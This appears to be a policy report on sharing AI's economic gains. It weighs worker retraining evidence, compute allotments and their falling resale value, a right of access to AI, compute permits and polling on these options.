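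Workers had to apply as a group, and an investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved more applications than others. Hyman (2018) realised in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that this made the choice of investigator something like a lottery.

Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 of 100 applications and a strict one approves 60 of 100 similar ones. If the lenient investigator's applicants later earn $1,000 a year more on average, the 20 extra approvals account for the whole difference, so the gain per extra approval is $1,000 divided by 0.2, or $5,000 a year. The method works only if investigators get their cases more or less at random and affect workers' lives in no other way. It also measures the effect on borderline cases, which may differ from the effect on obvious ones.

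Using records on about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approved workers earned close to $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained. They were also more likely to be in work and, in the places trade had hit hardest, more likely to change industry or move. The yearly earnings gain had disappeared by the tenth year, and gains also faded at Per Scholas in New York.

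The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), had reached the opposite conclusion. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this and three earlier studies as proof that the programme did not work.

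Hyman's comparison is more convincing because the two groups of workers had suffered similar layoffs. A worker whose whole factory has moved to Mexico is in worse trouble than a typical unemployed person of the same age and education, because other employers nearby may not need the skills she used there. Matching can't fully adjust for that. The matching study also followed workers for only four years, up to three of which they had spent in class.

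Hyman's results support training more strongly than they support a general entitlement to it, because TAA workers got years of tuition and an income to live on while they studied, which no national training account offers. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

A smaller part of TAA offered wage insurance instead of tuition. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half of the difference in pay for up to two years. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites recent evidence that this insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings over the longer term. For a 58-year-old clerk with a few working years left, wage insurance may make more sense than a two-year course.

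### Workers in jobs that AI could do

The main American training programme is now the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the one that the "gold standard" trial tested. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had trained under these programmes since 2012. The researchers scored each person's old occupation by how much of its work AI could do. According to an interview in Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, while movers and packagers had low scores.

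Training was not assigned by lottery, so the researchers matched each trainee with someone from a similar occupation in the same year who had received only help with finding a job. Trainees from AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter after the course, a gain of roughly 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more. Among the exposed trainees, those who aimed for another job with a lot of AI-exposed work gained 29% less than those who trained for something more general.

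In the latest version of the study, Hyman and colleagues add data for 2024 and report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. In August 2025, their explanation emphasised the tight labour market after the pandemic, when employers were willing to hire people they would normally have passed over. They now attribute the gains mainly to people moving into jobs that AI is less able to do, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

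A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, as much as the American cash trial paid each recipient. This estimate is probably too high for the average worker. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway. Trainees had similar earnings beforehand to the workers they were matched with, which reduces this concern, but earnings records don't show who is more determined or has a spouse who can look after the children. The randomised trial of the earlier programme found no detectable gain from access to training, although its control group could train elsewhere.

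The 2025 version could use only about 109,000 of nearly 1.7 million periods of training, mainly because many states don't record occupations. It followed people for nine months after they left the programme, and gains in other programmes have faded over several years. Most of the large gains came when employers were short of staff, which would no longer be true if AI caused widespread job losses.

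Jacobs and Canedy studied more than 23 million periods of participation in WIOA between 2017 and 2023, most by people who received only help finding work. After the programme, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Earnings often recovered, but few people moved to less routine work. Actual outcomes were worse than this suggests because the analysis leaves out people who did not find a job. Their measure covers older kinds of automation, not AI, so their findings don't directly contradict those of Hyman and colleagues.

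Only about 5% of participants received any training. About 200,000 people a year get a training voucher, at a total cost of $500 million. That is $2,500 each, less than a third of the cost of the Per Scholas course. Voucher holders choose from more than 75,000 courses without information that would let them compare results. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of the training in 2023–24. They had the best outcomes, though people who get one may be stronger candidates to begin with. A larger voucher would help people pay for longer courses, but it would not create more apprenticeships unless employers had jobs to offer.

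## Allocations of compute and access to AI

Altman's "universal basic compute" would give people part of an AI system's working time, which they could use themselves, sell to a company or donate to researchers. A training voucher helps workers earn a wage from employers who need them, whereas people might be able to sell their compute even if nobody wanted to hire them. Altman never went into further detail, according to TechSpot, and the value of the compute depends almost entirely on the details he left out.

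### A quantity, a fraction or a right

| | What a person receives | Can she sell it? | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | A set amount of use, such as 3,000 answers of a given standard | Possibly | Each answer becomes cheaper, so the resale value falls |
| Fixed fraction | A set part of total capacity, such as one 340-millionth | Possibly | The allotment grows with the data centres |
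| Right of access | Free or cheap use of a good enough model | No | The guarantee becomes cheaper to provide |

A "slice" of GPT-7's compute could mean an amount of compute or a share of the total. OpenAI's policy papers propose a right of access to AI. The company first argued for a "Right to AI" in August 2025, in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, published in Semafor. The article draws an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, which led to public education, the minimum wage and social security.

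OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper compares access to AI with mass literacy and with electrifying remote places, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities among those who should get affordable access. This access would be useful to them, but it would give them no ownership and have no resale value.

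### What $1,000 of answers is worth a year later

Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, an allotment of AI use at a fixed level of ability that sells for $1,000 today would sell for about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

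One example is a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of them correctly at about 30 cents a question, so $1,000 bought about 3,300 answers. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, and the same 3,300 answers cost $1.33. Someone with an allotment of 3,300 answers would still get all of them, but could sell them for very little.

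Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. They drop about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, which would leave between $100 and $200 of the original $1,000 after a year. Either way, nobody could rely on such an allotment as an income.

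The same trend makes it cheaper for a government to provide the access it promises. Paying for 20 of those science questions a day for each of 340 million Americans would have cost about $745 billion a year at early-2025 prices and about $1 billion at mid-2026 prices.

Guaranteeing everyone access to AI stays affordable only if people accept a model that falls further behind the best ones over time. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the most advanced models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, so a right to the best model would become more expensive every year. OpenAI doesn't propose such a right. Gardels quotes its paper as saying that participation in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need restrictions for safety. But a self-employed accountant with a useful, affordable model may be competing with a firm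 that runs a much stronger one.

### Why chips hold their value better

An allotment could also consist of hours on a particular chip. The price of an answer is the chip's hourly rent multiplied by the time the chip needs, and most of the recent fall in price has come from shorter times. If a task takes one hour on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, it costs $3. If a year later the task costs 23 cents, a thirteenth as much, while the rent has risen to $3.60, the chip must be finishing it in under four minutes. Someone with an hour of chip time could then do more than 15 such tasks instead of one, so she gains from the better software.

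Rents rise if cheaper answers lead companies to ask for many more of them, and fall if factories build chips faster than demand grows or if a new chip does the same work with less electricity.

Chip rental prices rose in 2026. The H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get newer chips were using old ones instead. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius then raised its list prices from 1 October.

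| Nvidia chip | Nebius price per hour before | From 1 October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

By late November, the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for the B200 GPU and $10.85 for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

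A few months of shortage are weak evidence about long-run prices. When H100s were scarce in 2023, some providers charged about $8 an hour for them. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). So $1,000 of H100 time at the 2023 peak would sell for about $340 three years later, whereas $1,000 of a fixed level of AI ability would sell for 46 cents if its price fell 13-fold a year. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies overestimate how long their chips will stay valuable. The 2026 shortage is evidence against his view so far, but chips do wear out, and an allotment tied to one model of chip would eventually be worth nothing.

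### A fraction of all capacity

A fraction of total capacity avoids this problem because it carries over to new chips as data centres replace old ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Capacity for agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The table assumes that the 2.6-fold growth continues.

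| What $1,000 buys today | Value after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability, price falling 13-fold a year | $77 | $6 |
| Fixed ability, price falling 5-fold a year | $200 | $40 |
| Fixed amount of computing, rent unchanged | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fraction of capacity, rent unchanged | $2,600 | $6,760 |
| Fraction of capacity, rent halving every year | $1,300 | $1,690 |

The gap between the first row and the last two matches the model of Growiec and colleagues, in which full automation makes software abundant and hardware scarce. In that model, a fraction of capacity gives people a claim on the scarce hardware, which a set amount of the abundant AI output does not.

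A fraction of a data centre's computing grows with the data centre, as a share in its ownership does, but it comes out before costs. Suppose a data centre sells $100 million of computing a year, spends $80 million on chips, power and staff, and keeps $20 million. If the public owned 10% of the shares, it would be entitled to $2 million of the profit. If the public instead received 10% of the computing free, the owners would lose $10 million of sales and half their profit. The allotment works like an oil royalty, which the state collects whether or not the driller makes money.

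Allotting a tenth of computing capacity to the public has an advantage over the dividends in Senator Sanders's plan, because even a company making losses has computing to hand over. But owners would build less, since they would pay for all of each new data centre and could sell only nine-tenths of its capacity. A government could ask the public to pay its share of the costs, but the allotment would then be much the same as a shareholding.

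Each person's share of compute is small when millions of people divide it. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, one of the largest suppliers of AI chips, shipped chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. If Americans shared that computing power equally, each would get 52 hours of H100 time a year, worth about $141 at October's transaction price before any running costs. To reach the $12,000 a year that the American cash trial paid, each person would need half an H100 running around the clock. The whole country would need 170 million H100s, or 85 times Broadcom's quarterly shipments, and nobody knows what an hour would rent for if that many chips were on the market.

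### Selling the allotment

Few people have a use for 52 hours on a data-centre chip, so most would sell their allotment. Companies would be the main buyers. They would probably buy through brokers who pool small allotments, because training a model requires thousands of connected chips at the same time and scattered hours are worth less to a developer.

A household that sells its compute allotment gets an income that varies with the market price. In the 30 days before 정's report, the hourly price of an H100 ranged from around $2.50 to more than $3. A tenant who sold 372 hours a month would have received about $1,000 at the early August price and about $1,220 at the early September price, while her rent stayed the same.

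The government could promise to buy everyone's compute hours at a fixed price, which would in effect make the allotment a cash payment. It could also index a cash payment to the price of compute if it wanted citizens' incomes to rise with demand for AI. People would avoid the broker's fee under either arrangement.

Cash is a less effective substitute for compute in Altman's third option, giving a slice away. If chips were in short supply and companies had reserved most of them, a cancer charity might not find any to rent, and donated computing time would help. This is a reason to reserve some capacity for public research, which doesn't require distributing it to every citizen first.

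### Using it oneself

Someone who keeps her allotment needs a device, an internet connection and a problem that AI can help with. To earn money from it, she also needs customers. OpenAI says a billion people already use ChatGPT, most of them without paying, so researchers have had time to study who gains.

The gains look most equal where an employer has organised the work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the least experienced agents gaining most. The assistant in effect passed on the best agents' habits. These workers had a steady queue of customers and a tool built for their task.

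People who have to decide for themselves what to ask can fare differently. In a trial in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners a free AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask for help with harder problems, and an adviser can't solve every problem of a failing shop. A universal allotment would resemble the Kenyan trial more than the call centre.

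In schools, the effect of a chatbot depends heavily on the teaching around it. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot under teachers' guidance. Test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for so short a course. By contrast, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary pupils an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. The pupils solved more practice problems, but they scored 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

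Wages have responded less than productivity. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to payroll records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, so the result may be out of date. But the likely reason for it still applies, which is that employers usually decide what to do with the time their workers save.

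Agents should reduce the skill a user needs, but they haven't removed the need for it. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, and someone still had to notice what was wrong.

If AI agents came to need little human help, skill would matter less, but income from an allotment of compute might not rise. Suppose an agent could translate a novel by itself. A translator with free compute could sell translations, but so could every other holder, and her customers could use their own allotments. Competition would push the price of a translation down to roughly the price of the compute it uses, so she would earn about as much by selling the compute. People would still benefit as consumers, because they could get the novel, a tutor or help with a tax form for next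 to nothing. A right of access to AI would provide that benefit just as well as an allotment.

A right to AI also brings money to the companies that sell access. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* objects that OpenAI wants governments to subsidise access to models like its own. The objection would be much weaker if the subsidy could also pay for rival or freely downloadable models. Two of OpenAI's August grants fund work on the idea. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, is drawing up a practical framework for such a right, and a Brazilian mathematics institute will evaluate it.

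### Permits to build compute and robots

A state could charge companies for permission to build compute instead of handing compute out. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, includes this policy in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

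In the scenario, the countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much compute anyone may build. Each state auctions permits up to its cap, and companies can trade them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe a limit of one doubling a year. Most of the permit money goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*.

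At $45,000 each, the total for about 260 million adults is $11.7 trillion a year, more than a third of current US output. The 2035 figure would require about eight times current output. Such sums are possible only in the economy the scenario describes, where 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed.

Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as a capital tax combined with a UBI, because ownership stays concentrated and only the proceeds are shared. They see one advantage over a tax, since companies pay before they build, when there is no income to hide or move abroad. This advantage is greater if inspectors watch the zones closely.

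Permits and a flat tax respond differently when demand for AI rises. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to build and install and will earn $50,000 over its life. Companies will bid up to $20,000 for a permit, so a cap of one million chips raises $20 billion, and a flat tax of $20,000 a chip would raise about the same. If demand for AI then jumps and each chip will earn $90,000, the permit price rises to $60,000 and the state collects $60 billion without passing a new law. With the flat tax, it still collects $20,000 a chip, and companies build more chips until earnings fall back to $50,000 a chip. Revenue from a percentage tax on capital income would also rise automatically, without limiting how much anyone builds.

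The permit revenue therefore depends on keeping compute scarce, which makes everything produced with it more expensive. Larsen and colleagues accept this because they want the delay for safety. A government that wanted only revenue would choose the tax.

Permits also don't cover chips that already exist. In the example, a company that built its chips before the cap earns the $90,000 on each without buying a permit, so the law would enrich current data centre owners unless the state taxed them too. And if companies pay only once per chip, the revenue ends when building stops, whereas a capital tax raises revenue every year. Permits that expire and have to be bought again would solve both problems. A harder problem is that voters who receive the dividend would gain in the short run if the government sold more permits than was safe.

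*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a market in rights to compute, but that market is meant to make companies use computing power efficiently and would not pay citizens.

### What governments have provided so far

Governments have subsidised compute for researchers and start-ups, or paid for access to chatbots, but none appears to have given its citizens compute that they can sell.

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers propose projects, and reviewers choose which ones get time on government and company computers. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot relied mainly on existing agency resources and computing donated by companies, and it supported several hundred projects in its first two years. It has helped academics who could not otherwise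 afford the chips, but it is not designed to reach the public.

India's scheme is larger. In 2024 the cabinet approved an AI programme of about 104 billion rupees, then roughly $1.25 billion, over five years. Private companies supply the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the rent for start-ups, researchers and students. By the end of 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of around 65 rupees, or 75 cents, an hour. Shared equally, they would give each of India's 1.4 billion people about 14 minutes of chip time a year, so the government had to choose who would get access. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received more than 4,000 chips for six months to train a model for Indian languages. Without a comparison group, it is hard to judge whether the subsidy created models that would not otherwise exist.

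Estonia's AI Leap programme, which started in September 2025, set out to give a whole age group, about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils, access to chatbots adapted for schools, and to train their teachers. The Turkish result suggests that adaptation and training will matter more than access. The first round left out final-year pupils, who could serve as a comparison group.

Companies have made most of the offers of AI access to whole populations. In 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of a cheaper paid plan, and Google and Perplexity made similar offers through India's largest mobile networks. These are very large-scale trial subscriptions, and the companies can start charging when they end. Malta's government has announced a scheme that gives residents a free year of a commercial AI service if they finish a short online course.

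The Guardian reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Britain's technology secretary had discussed giving all UK residents ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion, but that the minister had never taken the idea very seriously. The cost works out at up to about £29 a person, against a list price of £240 a year. If people had been given the £29 in cash, most would probably have spent it on something else.

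## What the public and economists say they prefer

Pollsters do not appear to have asked anyone about an allotment of compute, but since 2025 they have often asked Americans about public stakes in companies, dividends from AI, basic income, guaranteed jobs and retraining. Nearly all of these ideas can win a majority when people judge them one at a time, so high support for one idea means little on its own. It is more useful to compare results from different wordings of a question and to look at polls that offer the same people several options.

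### Half of each AI company

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) includes an experiment on the main idea of Senator Sanders's bill. The pollster told 849 adults that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Another 841 adults, picked at random, read the same sentence with Sanders's name in it.

Support was 69% in the first group and 64% in the second. A gap of about five points between groups of this size could be due to chance, so his name may have made no difference. Age mattered more. Without his name, 81% of people under 30 supported the idea, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over.

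Respondents could not answer "not sure". Verasight offered that option in a question about who should settle disputes over AI safety, and 35% chose it, so some of the 69% probably had no firm opinion. Respondents were also not told how much the fund would pay each person, and knowing the yearly amount might have changed some answers.

Polls find much less support for government ownership in general. Napolitan News Service (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) published polls in the month the government took its stake in Intel, and International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026) reports a later CNBC poll.

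| Poll | What people judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July 2026 | Government part-ownership of American companies | 19% | 49% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | A "significant ownership stake" in a private company | 23% | 56% |
| Napolitan, August 2025 | The Intel stake | 43% | 38% |
| The Washington Times, August 2025 | Stakes in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money | 62% | Not reported |
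| Verasight, June 2026 | Half the stock of AI companies, for a public fund | 69% | 32% |

In the CNBC poll, 32% were undecided. Even if all of them had been in favour, support would have been only 51%, so the missing "not sure" option cannot explain the whole gap between the top and bottom rows. A fund "owned by the American public" probably sounds better than government ownership, although presidential appointees would run Sanders's fund. AI companies are also unpopular. In the Verasight survey, 37% thought they did more harm than good and 27% thought the opposite. Support also rises when people hear what the government gave in return, as it did for Intel and the national security firms.

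*Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), from the People's Policy Project, a think tank that campaigns for public ownership, calls Sanders's proposal "incredibly popular across the political spectrum". But Verasight breaks down its published results by age, not party. The think tank's own September poll covered only Democratic voters. A large majority wanted public ownership of health care, and a slight majority wanted it for railways. Far more supported public ownership of AI than opposed it, but supporters apparently made up less than half of those polled.

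### Cash, and who pays for it

Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, reported in July 2026 that 59% of voters would tax AI companies to fund a basic income, but this was the least popular of four uses for the money. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, and better unemployment insurance had 70%.

Support was lower for a payment funded by consumers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 401 members of the public about paying every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax on all goods and services. Even if shops passed on the whole tax, an adult who spends less than $80,000 a year would receive more than they lost to it, so most people would gain. But only 47.9% supported the policy, and 30.3% opposed it. The two polls differ in other ways, so the tax may not explain the whole difference in support.

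Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in June to choose as many as they liked from a list of seven ideas. A tax on AI companies and data centres that pays a dividend to all Americans came first with 39.9%, followed by free retraining with 37.3%, easier unemployment benefits with 36.3% and an end to tax breaks for data centres with 35.9%. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so these four are close to a tie. The retraining option was for all workers, "to ensure optimal and safe AI use", rather than to help people who had lost their jobs start new careers.

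The share who ticked the dividend is far below the 69% who backed the stock transfer, but the two numbers measure different things. Someone who mildly likes an idea will say yes when asked about it directly, but may not pick it from a list.

### Jobs against cash

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people to choose one priority for protecting Americans from job losses caused by AI (*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Of those, 54% chose "creating good-paying jobs", 17% chose "direct income support", and 15% wanted the government to stay out of it. The rest were unsure.

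Party made surprisingly little difference. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 57% chose jobs, as did 53% of swing voters and 51% of Trump voters. The shares choosing income support were 21%, 15% and 13% respectively. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to want no intervention (22% against 8%).

The wording favoured jobs, however, because the job option promised good pay while the other promised enough money for "basic needs". Actual job guarantees, such as the Austrian pilot, have paid much less than a good wage. A fairer question would offer the same monthly sum with and without a job.

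ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that receives money from technology companies, calls the Blue Rose poll a Democratic Party messaging document. Blue Rose does test which arguments win votes for Democrats, and the poll's final slides cover this. But this criticism doesn't explain why most Trump voters also chose jobs.

CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing AI's gains, used Blue Rose's polling to compare far more policies. Its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies, which people judged after reading short arguments for and against. Of these, 61 had more supporters than opponents. Labour market and training policies did significantly better than income support, taxes or public ownership. At least a dozen policies led by 40 points or more, so the stock transfer's 37-point lead in the Verasight poll, where respondents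 read no counterarguments, is not exceptional.

Advocacy groups' polls show similar approval. In a June 2026 survey of working-class voters for Working Families Power, 84% supported free training for workers displaced by AI, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The least popular idea in the survey, a tax on companies that replace workers, had 69% support.

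When people answer in their own words, they mostly suggest other work to do. For *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote about how people should earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI does more of the work. The most common answers concerned care, teaching and other work that depends on human contact. Republicans most often recommended a skilled trade. Democrats mentioned a basic income about seven times as often as Republicans did. However, the question asked what people should *do*, which steers respondents towards work.

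Few of these pollsters published results by income. The closest is a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative. Semafor reported that four in ten people earning $100,000 or more in that poll expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. Poorer workers may therefore have more reason to want protection, but the poll doesn't show which kind they would choose.

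### Where economists disagree with the public

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same six policies to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The table shows the percentage of each group who would adopt each policy with at most minor changes. It leaves out the sixth policy, a large federal programme of AI research.

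| Policy, as described to respondents | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for two years of retraining, from a small payroll tax | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of pay for up to 18 months, from employers' payroll taxes | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% value-added tax | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
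| A tax on heavy AI electricity use, paid out to consumers as cheques | 30.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one, from a 0.5% value-added tax | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

Economists and the public clearly disagree about the job guarantee and the electricity tax, but they nearly agree on retraining and unemployment benefits. The gap on basic income could be due to chance, since the sample included only 69 economists.

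The main objections to a basic income were that people would work less and that the 15% tax would hold back the economy. The median economist expected the payment to lower the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points and to leave growth unchanged. A fall in participation is plausible because the American cash trial, which paid the same sum, also reduced employment.

The job guarantee is more puzzling, because economists expected it to raise labour force participation more than any other policy. Karger and colleagues infer that economists were weighing broader considerations. One may have been cost, because the tax in the question is far too small to fund the guarantee. The paper assumes that a 0.7% value-added tax raises about $120 billion a year, so a 0.5% tax would raise about $86 billion. At $55,820 a job, the figure Paul, Darity and Hamilton used, that would pay for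 about 1.5 million jobs, while their own plan was for 9.7 million. By the same reckoning, the tax in the basic income question would raise about $2.6 trillion of the $3.1 trillion needed. The public was comparing a job guarantee at a small fraction of its likely cost with a basic income at most of its cost, which must explain some of the guarantee's popularity.

The economists' enthusiasm for retraining fits the future they expect. On average, they gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was 6% unemployment and a fall in the labour share from about 55% to 45%. By the formula of Growiec and colleagues, training would still reduce inequality about two-thirds as much under those conditions as it does today.

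Several economists in the survey doubted that retraining could keep pace with rapid progress. But Karger and colleagues asked the economists which policies they supported in general, without specifying how fast AI would advance, and did not ask about public ownership. The answers therefore don't show what the economists would recommend if most paid work disappeared. Opinion may have changed since the survey. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI, according to Newsday, though people who sign such letters are not representative of the profession.

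The public is more pessimistic about work. In the Verasight survey, 72% agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar result from an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, in which people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. People who expect jobs to disappear have good reason to want a government job guarantee.

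### Whether people would still want jobs

Blue Rose has also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Even among Trump voters, broad sharing was more popular than private ownership. But respondents also preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working, but fewer than 30% of them did.

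These answers are compatible, because a country could own the machines in common and still offer everyone a job. Advocates of ownership and advocates of guaranteed work may therefore not have to compete for supporters, although a government would have to pay for both policies.

It is less clear whether the preference for jobs would last. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 68% of American workers did say they would keep working after winning $10 million in a lottery. But a lottery winner lives among people who still have jobs, and she keeps her colleagues and her standing if she stays at work.

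In Ramamurti, younger and older Americans leaned towards a job guarantee, while middle-aged people were more evenly split. Many of the older respondents must be retired and already living on a regular payment that doesn't require work, so some of them may have been saying what other people ought to do rather than what they want for themselves. Such views about duty could weaken in a generation that grew up with little paid work, or harden if a shrinking number of workers resented paying for everyone else.

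Scarcity could also make work more attractive, as it may have done for the refugees in Bangladesh who gave up money to keep working. Their choice is better evidence than a poll because they lost money by making it, though few people elsewhere live as they did.

Polls are a reasonable guide to what could pass now. A politician who wanted to share AI's gains would do better to start with training and jobs than with monthly cheques, and to tax AI companies instead of shoppers. A policy's popularity, however, is a poor guide to whether it would work. Retraining is the favourite of both economists and the public, yet randomised trials of the broad federal programmes were disappointing. The retraining programme in the survey by Karger and colleagues, worth up to $50,000 a person, would be far more generous, and no trial has tested anything like it on a national scale.

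A policy can also gain support once people have experienced it, which polls taken beforehand would miss. Alaska's politicians now campaign on the size of the state's dividend, which was first paid in 1982.
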